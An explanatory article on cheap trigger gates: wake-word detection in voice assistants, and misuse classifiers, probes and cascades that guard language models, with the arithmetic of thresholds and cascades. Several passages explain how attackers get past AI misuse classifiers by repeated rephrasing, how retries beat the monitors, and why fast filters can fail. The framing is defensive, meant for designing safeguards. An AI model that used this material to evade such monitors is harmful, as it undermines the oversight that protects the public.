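# Cheap triggers that decide when a more capable or more invasive AI component may run

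## What a trigger gate is and how it can fail

In a trigger gate, a small test that needs few resources controls whether a larger, more resource-intensive or more intrusive component runs. The test is the trigger, and the component it controls is the gated component. Examples include voice assistants with wake words, cameras that start when a motion sensor fires, and some of the strongest AI models, which companies place behind classifiers (programs that sort requests into allowed and suspect).

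An Amazon Echo speaker in a kitchen has its microphones on, but it checks the sound for only one thing, the acoustic pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores no audio and sends none to the company's servers until it detects that pattern or somebody presses a button. Then a light turns blue and the speaker streams the request, along with a fraction of a second of sound from before the word. (Some optional modes let people carry on talking to Alexa without repeating the word.)

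The second case is Claude Fable 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic considered the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology dangerous in the wrong hands, so it launched the model with classifiers meant to detect such uses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The classifiers check every request. If none fires, Fable answers. If one does fire, for example on a request for help building malware, the system runs the request again on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user about the switch. Handing a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called a fallback.

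### The parts of a gate

Every gate starts from some signal. For a wake word, it is the last few seconds of sound, which the device holds in a buffer. For Fable, it is the user's message plus everything else the model reads, including web search results and files, so a document can set off a classifier even when the user typed nothing suspicious. The signal can also come from inside the model that the trigger guards. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes anyway as it processes text.

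The trigger computes a score from the signal. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (Gruenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google detector whose score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the sounds of the keyword appear in the right order. The score is a measure of confidence and can be wrong. A keyword spoken clearly in a quiet room will probably score high, but the same voice may not if a tap is running.

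The trigger fires when its score exceeds a threshold. People choose this threshold and can usually change it without retraining anything, so it is the easiest part of a gate to adjust and to set badly.

The last part of a gate is what happens when it fires and when it doesn't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule for Google's language model. If the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure against misuse, and otherwise the model continues generating its answer. The countermeasure can be mild or severe. Anthropic's fallback still gives the user an answer, but the conversation pauses if the user has turned automatic switching off, and a request that tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning is blocked with no fallback. A false alarm is therefore much worse for the user in some of these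 cases than in others, so an error rate means little unless one knows what the gate does when it fires.

### Four outcomes

There are four possible outcomes, because an input either is or isn't the kind the trigger is meant to detect, and the trigger either fires or doesn't.

| Outcome | Smart speaker | Guarded language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: the trigger fires, rightly | The owner says the wake word and the speaker records | A dangerous request goes to the weaker model |
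| Miss: the trigger stays silent when it should fire | The owner says the wake word and nothing happens | The strong model receives a dangerous request |
| False alarm: the trigger fires when it should not | The speaker records a conversation nobody addressed to it | A harmless request goes to the weaker model |
| Correct rejection: the trigger stays silent, rightly | The conversation stays in the room | The strong model answers a harmless request |

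The names come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty that researchers first applied to the limits of the human senses. *Beyond detection rate* gives a short primer. Other fields call a false alarm a false positive or, for wake words, a false accept, and they call a miss a false negative or a false reject.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector. Gruenstein and colleagues measured this tradeoff on their small first detector, using 924 hours of television sound and 65,581 recordings of people saying the keyword. At a strict setting, the detector fired wrongly once every two hours and missed 4.1% of keywords. At a lenient setting, it fired wrongly ten times an hour and missed 1.2%.

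Published figures often combine hits and false alarms. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes both, so it shows only that fewer than 5% of sessions had a false alarm. It doesn't cover misses, which can't be counted without an independent way of knowing which inputs were dangerous.

The chance that a firing is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are of the kind the trigger is meant to detect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. A positive result is therefore right only about 1% of the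 time. The paper is mainly about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins, where real attacks are rarer still. A misuse classifier on a popular chatbot presumably faces a similar problem, since most people who ask about viruses don't plan to release one.

### Default-off and default-on gates

A gate is default-off or default-on depending on whether the gated component runs when the trigger hasn't fired. The speaker's wake word is a default-off gate, since recording and transmission stay off until the trigger fires. With a misuse classifier, the strong model runs unless the trigger fires, so the gate is default-on.

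The unsafe error is the one that lets the gated component run when it should not, which is a false alarm in a default-off gate and a miss in a default-on gate. The opposite error, which keeps the component from running when it should, is also a problem but usually a milder one. For example, the owner has to repeat the wake word, or a biology student gets an answer from a weaker model.

Cautious tuning therefore means a high threshold for a wake-word detector but a low one for a misuse classifier. The makers of both tend to prefer triggers that fire readily. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reports in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) that developers who process speech remotely tend to set a relatively low threshold on the device, so the owner almost never has to repeat the word, and use a stricter check on their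 servers to weed out mistakes. But the audio has already left the room by the time the servers run that check. Anthropic also accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5, but those errors were on the safe side, whereas the speaker makers accept errors on the unsafe side for the sake of convenience.

The two designs also behave differently when a trigger stops firing altogether. With a broken wake-word detector, the speaker stops responding and its owner notices within a day. When a misuse classifier fails this way, the strong model answers every request. Ordinary users see only an improvement, and anyone who exploits the gap has no reason to report it, so somebody has to test a default-on gate to find this failure.

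One system can contain both designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic built as a cascade, a chain of tests that starts with the one using the least compute and in which each stage passes on only what it flags. The whole chain is a default-on gate for the guarded model, but the first classifier is a default-off gate for the second, which runs only when the first flags something. A false alarm at the first stage wastes a little compute and refuses nobody. A miss there is much worse, because the better second classifier never examines the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from their red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. The escalation rate, the share of inputs one stage passes to the next, was about 10%.

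### Why the test is cheap

The oldest reason for using a trigger is to save energy. Gruenstein and colleagues wanted a phone to listen for its keyword all day on less than 1% of its battery, which ruled out running the main processor continuously. They put a 13-kilobyte model on a low-power chip and let it wake a larger detector, which briefly draws ten to a hundred times as much current. Data centers have a similar problem with computing costs. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Cunningham and colleagues' final cascade, which used a probe as its first stage, needed less than a fortieth of the computing used by a single large classifier that examined every exchange.

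Privacy is a reason to use a trigger gate regardless of energy use. A detector small enough to run inside the speaker can examine sound without sending it anywhere. Under EDPB guidance, using a person's audio generally requires either that person's consent or a request that the audio is used to carry out. The EDPB considers it highly unlikely that an accidental activation could count as valid consent. A company that discovers a recording made this way should delete it unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

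With misuse, the gated component is the source of the danger. AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues judge that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone. A classifier can also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It narrowed the classifier in August 2026 but kept a safety margin, deliberately blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

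A trigger that is good enough to save power can be far too weak to contain a risk. Google's first-stage detector typically woke the larger one a few times per hour under continuous speech. That is acceptable for the battery, because each mistake uses only a moment of extra current and only the total matters. But if the same detector directly controlled whether a speaker sent audio to a company, five false alarms an hour would produce 80 unwanted recordings over sixteen hours of talk. Even with a low average rate, a single recording could expose someone's medical conversation.

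Misuse is harder still to gate, because handling most requests safely does not offset the harm from one that gets through, and because the people sending the requests may be trying to get past the gate. An attacker whom a classifier blocks can rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban accounts that keep setting off its classifiers, but an error rate measured on ordinary traffic is still a poor guide to what a determined person can do.

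### The least capable part decides

In all of these gates, the least capable part of the system decides when the most capable part acts. If the trigger understood its inputs as well as the gated component does, it would probably take about as much compute to run, and there would be little reason to have it.

How much this matters depends on the question the trigger has to answer. A tiny model can recognize one fixed phrase reasonably well because that is far easier than understanding speech, but recognizing a dangerous request can be nearly as hard as answering it. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request about such work could come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

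Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theoretical version of this worry in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, there are some language models for which any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out a general guarantee for fast filters that run outside the model. It does not show that any particular classifier in use today must fail, because the models in the proof are contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge.

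An activation probe works from inside the strong model, using computation the model has already done, so it can be very cheap to run without losing a corresponding amount of information. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes of Kramár and colleagues performed about as well as Gemini models instructed to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But earlier probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Drift exposes this kind of weakness. Drift is any change in the inputs, the guarded model or the meaning of the labels that makes a trigger's measured error rates out of date. New designs largely fixed the problem with long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

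## The arithmetic of thresholds and cascades

The right threshold for a trigger depends mostly on how bad each kind of error is. If the trigger's score is a probability, a short calculation based on the severity of the two errors gives the threshold. Cascades take more arithmetic, and it is easy to multiply error rates that shouldn't be multiplied together.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a misuse classifier estimates a probability p that a request is harmful. Write L_false for the loss from blocking a harmless request and L_miss for the loss from answering a harmful one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking does damage only if the request was harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. Answering does damage only if the request was harmful, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Blocking is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second,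 which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, so the system should block a request even when it is 99.9% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general formula in which correct decisions can also have losses, and points out that a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

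The same formula works for a default-off gate. For a wake word, p is the probability that somebody said the word, and L_false is the loss from an unwanted recording. If an unwanted recording is nine times as bad as having to repeat the word, the smart speaker should start recording only when p exceeds 0.9.

The stakes can also differ between inputs. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and costs it $20 in customer annoyance if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 34%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Similarly, a misuse classifier could have a much lower threshold for nerve agents than for lock-picking.

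All of this assumes that p is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the requests with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Many classifiers aren't calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common type, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even though they tend to rank examples in the right order, and recommends finding the best threshold for them by experiment. Calibration is especially hard to check near 0.0001, because a developer would need to label hundreds of thousands of requests with that score to find a few dozen harmful ones.

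A classifier can also be calibrated for the wrong base rate. Developers often train on a set in which harmful examples are far more common than in real traffic. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the probabilities afterwards. In its simplest form, it divides the classifier's odds by the odds of harm in the training set and multiplies the result by the odds in real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one real request in 10,000 is. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training set, which become 9 to 9,999 in real traffic, a probability of about 0.0009. That is still nine times the threshold of 0.0001. The rarity of harm and the high cost of a miss almost exactly cancel here, so the company should block at a raw score of about 0.5. The correction works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. If real attackers write differently from the harmful examples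 in the training set, the corrected probabilities can be badly wrong.

Developers don't always put explicit numbers on the two losses. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms among ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. Because these weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can count for more than a single false alarm, even though its weight is ten times smaller. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

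They had first given misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. Their preferred probe design then missed 8.6% of short attacks, down from 16.7%, and fired on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, up from 0.2%.

### A worked example with two stages

Suppose a two-stage cascade receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Stage one catches 98% of the harmful requests and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Stage two examines only the requests that stage one flagged. It catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

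| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by stage one | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by both stages | 93 | 500 | 16% |

The cascade catches about 93 of the 100 harmful requests and raises 500 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 16%. Most people it blocks have done nothing wrong, even though it flags only one in 2,000 harmless requests.

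Tracking the odds also gives the 16%. Each stage multiplies the odds of harm by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 19.6 for stage one and 95 for stage two. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on language models that search for security holes, applies the same method to a scorer and a second judge. One in 20 of the candidate findings is real, and adding the judge raises precision from 14% to 57%. Both of those stages are much weaker than the ones in the table, but they reach higher precision because their target is 500 times as common.

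When the base rate is low, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If stage two caught every harmful request it received, precision would rise only from 15.7% to 16.4%, but if it flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones instead of 1%, precision would rise to 65%. Axelsson found the same pattern for a small computer network in which two log records in 100,000 belong to a break-in. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Reducing its detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%.

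If a person has to investigate each flag, 16% may not be good enough. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and similar plants, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If a flag only sends the request to a weaker model, 16% may be fine.

By the cost rule, a 16% probability of harm is more than enough to justify blocking. When a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth blocking any request with a probability of harm above 0.0001, and the requests that stage one flags already average 0.002. Stage two then clears about 49,500 of them, including about 5 harmful ones, so a cleared request still has a probability of harm of about 0.0001, right at the threshold. The second stage is therefore barely worthwhile. It prevents 49,495 false alarms but adds 4.9 misses, so it stops being worthwhile once a miss is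 more than about 10,100 times as bad as a false alarm. Beyond that point, the company should either lower the second threshold or block the 5% of traffic that stage one flags.

### What a cascade costs to run

Let c1 be the cost of running stage one on an input, c2 the cost of running stage two, and q the escalation rate. Every input goes through stage one, and a share q also goes through stage two, so the average cost per input is

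c1 + q × c2

In the example, q is 5%. If stage two uses 20 times as much compute as stage one, the cascade uses 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per request on average, whereas running stage two on every request would use 20. In general, a cascade uses less compute than its second stage alone whenever c1 is less than (1 − q) × c2.

The formula also shows where further savings could come from. In an early version of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that they report. Escalating less would have saved little, so most further savings had to come from reducing the first stage's compute.

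Nearly all requests that reach stage two are harmless (49,995 of 50,093 in the example), so the escalation rate is almost equal to stage one's false-alarm rate. This is why cascades work best when the target is rare. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) shows that a cascade can greatly reduce how often a detector has to run on microscope images if the objects of interest are sparse. The saving was larger for three-dimensional images than for two-dimensional ones.

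The 2 units per request in the example are only an average, though. If a news event or a coordinated attack pushed the escalation rate from 5% to 50%, the average would rise to 11 units, and the company would need spare computing capacity to handle the increase.

### The first stage limits detection

The system blocks a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so the overall detection rate is the product of the two stages' rates, 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93. This product can't exceed the first stage's rate, because the second stage's rate is at most 1. Even with a perfect second stage, the system would catch only 98 of every 100 harmful requests, because the first stage would miss the other two.

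The first threshold should therefore be loose, especially since a false alarm at that stage doesn't block anyone. Suppose a lower threshold lets stage one catch 99.5% of the harmful requests while flagging 15% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 94.5 harmful requests instead of 93.1, and the compute per request doubles from 2 units to 4. If stage two still flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, false alarms triple to 1,500. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because the newly escalated requests had lower suspicion scores at stage one, and stage two should clear many of them easily.

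Whether this is worthwhile again depends on the losses. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra 1.4 catches justify about 14,000 more false alarms, far above the 1,000 actually added. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, they justify just 140, and the original threshold is better.

### The face detector behind the design

Much of this arithmetic goes back to a program that finds faces in photographs, described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). The program slides a small window across the picture, repeats this at many sizes, and checks at each position whether the window contains a face. The base rate was extremely low, since the main test set of 130 pictures had 507 faces and about 75 million windows.

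The program compares the brightness of neighboring rectangles within the window. Its first stage checks only whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks and whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose, which takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered this stage's threshold until it passed every face in a validation set. It then also passed 40% of the windows without a face. A rejection at any stage ends the process for that window.

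They credit an earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues, in which a fast neural network picked out candidates for a slower one, and they extended that design from two stages to 38.

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), the journal version of their paper, explains why a series of weak stages can form a strong detector. Suppose ten stages each pass 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-face windows that reach them. Together they pass 0.99^10, or about 90%, of the faces, but only 0.30^10, or about 6 in a million, of the non-face windows. A stage can be poor at rejecting non-faces, but it has to pass nearly every face because losses compound across stages. At 95% per stage, ten stages would find only about 60% of the faces.

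The full cascade contains 6,060 brightness comparisons, but on the test pictures it made only eight per window on average. It ran about 15 times as fast as the quickest well-tested rival. With a threshold that produced 50 false detections across the test set, it found 91.4% of the faces.

A smaller experiment by Viola and Jones separated the effect of the cascade from the quality of the classifiers. They trained one classifier with 200 comparisons and a cascade of ten stages with 20 comparisons each. The two were about equally accurate at detecting faces, but the cascade was almost ten times as fast.

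Developers of AI safeguards have since applied the idea inside a single activation probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that starts with a linear test and adds more complex terms only while the result remains uncertain, so evaluation can stop early for clearly harmful prompts as well as clearly harmless ones. This often performed about as well as running the full probe on every prompt, while using only slightly more parameters than the linear test.

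### When the rates don't multiply

The ten-stage calculation is correct because Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the inputs that reach that stage, and rates defined this way always multiply. The rates are harder to achieve than they look, since the windows that survive the early stages most resemble faces. Viola and Jones note that later stages have higher false-alarm rates for the same detection rate. They train each stage on the mistakes of the previous ones and let later stages make more comparisons.

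A developer who tests each stage separately on general traffic can multiply the results only if the stages err independently, meaning that harmless inputs flagged by stage one are no more likely than other harmless inputs to be flagged by stage two.

In the worked example, suppose stage two's 1% false-alarm rate was measured on all harmless requests. Stage two would then flag 9,999 of them if it ran on every request. If the two stages' errors are independent, stage one escalates about 500 of those 9,999. But if stage one wrongly flags every harmless request that stage two would flag, it escalates all 9,999, stage two blocks them, and precision falls from 16% to below 1%.

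Overlapping misses increase the number of harmful requests the cascade catches. If stage one misses two of the 100 harmful requests and stage two would miss five, the cascade catches 93 when no request is missed by both stages, and 95 when stage one's two misses are among stage two's five. So when both stages have to fire, correlated errors mainly cause extra false alarms.

When each layer can block a request by itself, as when a model trained to refuse has a classifier in front of it, an attacker has to get past both. If the layers miss 2% and 5% of attacks independently, 0.1% get through. If the second layer also misses every attack that the first one misses, 2% get through, the same as with the first layer alone.

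The stages' errors are likely to be correlated. Any classifier trained on examples of people planning to poison someone will probably treat a toxicologist's question about lethal doses as suspicious. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* also says that detectors may err together because some samples are inherently difficult. According to *Agentic Security*, stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and running two prompts on one model amounts to "one detector with extra latency".

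Viola and Jones trained three face detectors on different initial sets of non-faces, with slightly different settings, and kept only the detections on which at least two agreed. At the strictest setting, with ten false detections, the vote found 81.1% of the faces, compared with 76.1% for the single detector. At the looser settings, the vote gained at most 1.3 percentage points. They call the improvement modest and attribute its small size to correlated errors.

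Using different kinds of evidence probably helps more than retraining the same kind of detector. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on the guarded model's activations and a separate text classifier were more robust together than either was alone. A developer can also measure stage two's error rates on requests that stage one has flagged, which avoids having to assume that the two stages' errors are independent.

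### Small rates over many trials

An error rate per input can look negligible and still add up over a long session. If each trial has a probability p of going wrong and the trials are independent, the chance that none of n trials goes wrong is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, a user who asks one question will almost never see one, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 turns is 18%. Even the cascade in the example, which flags 0.05% of harmless requests, would interrupt almost 10% of harmless sessions of that length. This matters most for AI agents, which can take hundreds of steps on one task and may lose their work if a false alarm stops them.

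The trials can also be parts of a single input. A probe that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and fires on the highest score has more chances to fire wrongly on a longer text. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested fired on 1.1% of harmless short prompts but on 82% of harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. A likely reason is that these chances accumulated over the longer prompts. Their preferred design, which averages scores over ten tokens at a time before taking the highest, fired on 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones. Cunningham and colleagues also average their probe's scores over neighboring tokens in training, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole exchange flagged.

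An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request and has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries. With a 1% chance per try, reaching 63% takes only a hundred tries. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% over a thousand tries, the classifier could let through only about one try in 100,000. The cascade in the example misses 6.9% of harmful requests, so an attacker would have about an even chance of success after ten tries if each rephrasing counted as an independent try.

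The average success rate doesn't show how much retrying helps. If every harmful question has a 20% chance of getting through on each try, at least one of ten tries succeeds 89% of the time. But if a fifth of the questions always get through and the rest never do, the average is also 20%, and retrying doesn't help.

Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the chance separately for each question. They had a language model attack their system with 100 harmful requests, running each attack 20 times with up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacking model received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They then used the formula to calculate how often the attacker would have succeeded by repeating its first turn instead. Repetition succeeded more often for every number of turns above one, so in this setup the attacker gained more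 from extra tries than from feedback.

False alarms are unevenly distributed in the same way. A rate of 0.1% per turn could mean that 18% of 200-turn sessions are interrupted at least once, or that most users are never interrupted while a small group of virologists is flagged repeatedly.

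## How a voice assistant detects its wake word

A voice assistant usually answers only after the sound of its wake word has passed several tests. Each test is more accurate than the one before and uses more computing power, and in some products the last one runs on the company's servers. Most of the published detail comes from designs that Google, Apple and Amazon described between 2017 and 2023, but the basic arrangement is still in use. McClure explains in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* (2026) that Echo speakers still listen constantly for the wake word without constantly recording.

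### The buffer and the always-on detector

The microphone's signal first goes into a ring buffer, a small block of memory in which new sound overwrites the oldest. Amazon (2023) says the Echo keeps this buffer in temporary memory. Google's 2017 phone detector kept two seconds of sound, long enough to hold the keyword. Gruenstein and colleagues report that this took 64 of the 128 kilobytes of memory on a typical low-power chip, that the program and its lookup tables took another 37, and that the detector's neural network had to fit into 13 kilobytes.

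A small detector continuously examines incoming sound. In the version Apple described around the release of iOS 17 in 2023, a neural network estimates how likely each short slice of sound is to be silence, background noise or one of 21 fragments of the speech sounds in the trigger phrases. A second step finds the sequence of fragments that best matches the phrase and turns it into a score. If the score is too low, the phone discards the sound before anything has left the device.

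On the iPhone 6, "Hey Siri" worked only while the phone was charging. The 6S and later models have a low-power processor that stays on, so they can listen for the phrase at any time.

### A larger model on the same device

When the small detector fires, the main processor wakes up and runs a larger model on the buffered sound. In Google's 2017 tests, the larger model alone raised 0.03 false alarms an hour and missed 3.1% of keywords. Adding a lenient first detector, which fired wrongly ten times an hour, reduced false alarms to 0.02 an hour but increased misses to 3.5%. A strict first detector, which fired wrongly once every two hours, reduced false alarms to 0.006 an hour but increased misses to 5.6%. The 0.006 figure is rough because it amounts to about six false alarms in 924 hours of television.

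If the two models missed keywords independently, the combined miss rates would be 4.3% and 7.1%. The real rates are lower because the models tend to miss the same recordings. Gruenstein and colleagues trained both models on the same data to get this overlap.

*Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles* (López, Luque and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar design from the Spanish phone company Telefónica. It lists 144,400 operations for the always-on model and 456.6 million for running the stronger model continuously. This ratio of about 3,000 probably overstates the difference, because the smaller figure is about what this type of network needs for a single time step, and each 1.5-second window has 29 steps. The whole window would take about 4 million operations, roughly a hundredth of the stronger model's total. On a phone, the first stage took 25 milliseconds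 and the second, the verification network, took 475, though the second stage runs while the user is still talking.

The Telefónica verifier combines the internal results of both models. In the heaviest noise, it had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate) of 0.843, compared with 0.829 for the stronger model alone and 0.710 for the small one. The confidence intervals for the first two scores overlap, and the researchers didn't test a cascade in which the stronger model does the checking by itself. Their results support having a second stage, but they don't show that combining the two models is worth the added complexity.

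### Checking who is speaking

A phone then checks whether the voice belongs to its owner. During setup, the owner typically says three phrases in Google's design or five in Apple's, and the phone stores a numerical signature of the voice. It computes a signature for each new candidate and accepts the candidate if the two signatures are similar enough. In Google's 2017 cascade, this check cut false alarms by a factor of 5 to 10 and added less than one percentage point to the miss rate. It worked well because most false alarms came from television, radio or other people.

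Voice matching doesn't help when the owner says something that sounds like the trigger phrase, such as "seriously" for "Hey Siri". *Improving Voice Trigger Detection with Metric Learning* (Nayak, Higuchi and colleagues, 2022) describes an Apple detector that compares both the words and the voice with the owner's earlier recordings. At one false alarm per 100 hours, it missed 2.37% of trigger phrases, compared with 3.80% for a detector that treated all speakers alike. The test phrases came from 72 people recorded under controlled conditions, so both detectors may miss more in ordinary homes. Voice matching is also less useful on a shared kitchen speaker, which should respond to guests.

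### Waiting for the next words

The words after a trigger phrase also help with detection, because people ask assistants for a limited range of things. In *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020), Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues found that the ten most common next words accounted for 80% of cases. Their Apple design computes one score 0.3 seconds after the phrase and, if that score is too low, another after 2 seconds.

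Only 3% of genuine triggers had to wait 2 seconds for the late score. The rest still took 0.3 seconds, so the average delay rose by 17%, from 0.3 to 0.35 seconds. At one false alarm per 100 hours, the miss rate fell by 66%. The late score helped most when background noise was loud, when the speaker mumbled the phrase but then made a clear request, or when someone repeated the phrase after a failed first try. Waiting 2 seconds every time would have given about the same accuracy with nearly six times the average delay.

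Apple's 2023 system checks the whole request in three further ways. One model uses only the sound. Another uses the alternative transcriptions the speech recognizer considered, since noise tends to produce more competing guesses than a real request does. A third uses the text to predict whether the person was talking to Siri or just mentioned the name. Recent devices do all of this locally.

### What reaches the servers

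Amazon runs its final wake word check in the cloud. Under its *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a device sends the half second of sound before the wake word, the wake word itself, and everything after it until the server signals it to stop. The server checks for the wake word again and discards the utterance if it doesn't find it. *Tiny-CRNN* (Khursheed, Jose and colleagues, 2021) explains that the work is split this way because a model in the cloud doesn't have to fit within a small device's memory and processing limits.

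According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, customers can review and delete their recordings, including audio from false wakes, so the company evidently keeps at least some of that audio until they delete it. Amazon says the microphone button disconnects power to the microphones, so customers can press it to be certain that nothing gets sent.

A false alarm can pass all these checks and produce a sensible transcript, for example when a television character says something like the wake word and then a sentence that resembles a command. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) tested a further check at Samsung that runs after transcription but before the assistant responds. A language model judges from the sound, the text and the context whether the user meant to wake the device, and suppresses the response if its confidence that they didn't reaches a threshold.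 The test used 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of them unintended.

At a threshold of 0.85, the basic version stopped 55% of the unintended activations but also 21% of genuine requests with noise or other audio problems. At 0.90, it stopped 25% and 11%, respectively. The researchers then added notes on past mistakes, which the system infers from reactions such as "stop" or a repeated command. At 0.90, this version did better on both counts, stopping 41% of the unintended activations and 6.5% of the genuine requests, although the test included some of the cases the system had learned from. It still let through most of the unintended activations, which had already passed every earlier stage and were presumably the hardest to detect.

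### Why false alarms have an hourly rate

Speech engineers usually report a false reject rate, the share of spoken wake words that the detector misses, but they count false alarms per hour. A false alarm rate can't be calculated the same way because the detector runs continuously and the sound it receives isn't naturally divided into items to count.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, tested a detector that examines a 1.5-second window of sound every tenth of a second, making 36,000 decisions an hour. An error rate of 1% per decision would mean 360 wrong decisions an hour. The researchers set a limit of 0.5 false alarms an hour, or one for every 72,000 decisions. Because neighboring windows overlap, they counted a run of firings as one event, and a new event only after the score had dropped below the threshold and at least a second had passed.

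An hourly rate also lets a developer estimate how many false alarms a household will get and what share of activations they will make up. At 0.1 false alarms per hour of speech, a home with six hours of television a day would get about four a week. Those would be about 6% of all activations if the family also uses the assistant ten times a day, but about 70% if the family uses it only twice a week.

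### Choosing the operating point

To set the threshold, a developer runs the detector on recordings of the wake word and on many hours of other sound, then calculates the miss rate and the number of false alarms per hour at every possible threshold. Plotting one against the other gives a detection error tradeoff curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold, and the point the developer picks is called the operating point. Developers usually decide how many false alarms are tolerable and read off the miss rate at that point.

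Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues at Meta, in *Handling the Alignment for Wake Word Detection* (2023), cite user research which found that people are usually satisfied when a device misses about 5% of wake words at 0.1 false alarms an hour. For many uses, 10% is acceptable. They also found that which of two detectors misses fewer wake words can depend on the false alarm rate, so developers need to know the rate they will accept before choosing one. Training with the exact timing of each speech sound in the recordings led to fewer misses above 0.5 false alarms an hour, but training without it worked better at low rates. At 0.1 an hour, the best miss rate was 4.7% without the timing and 6.5% with it.

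| Detector | False alarms per hour | Wake words missed |
|---|---|---|
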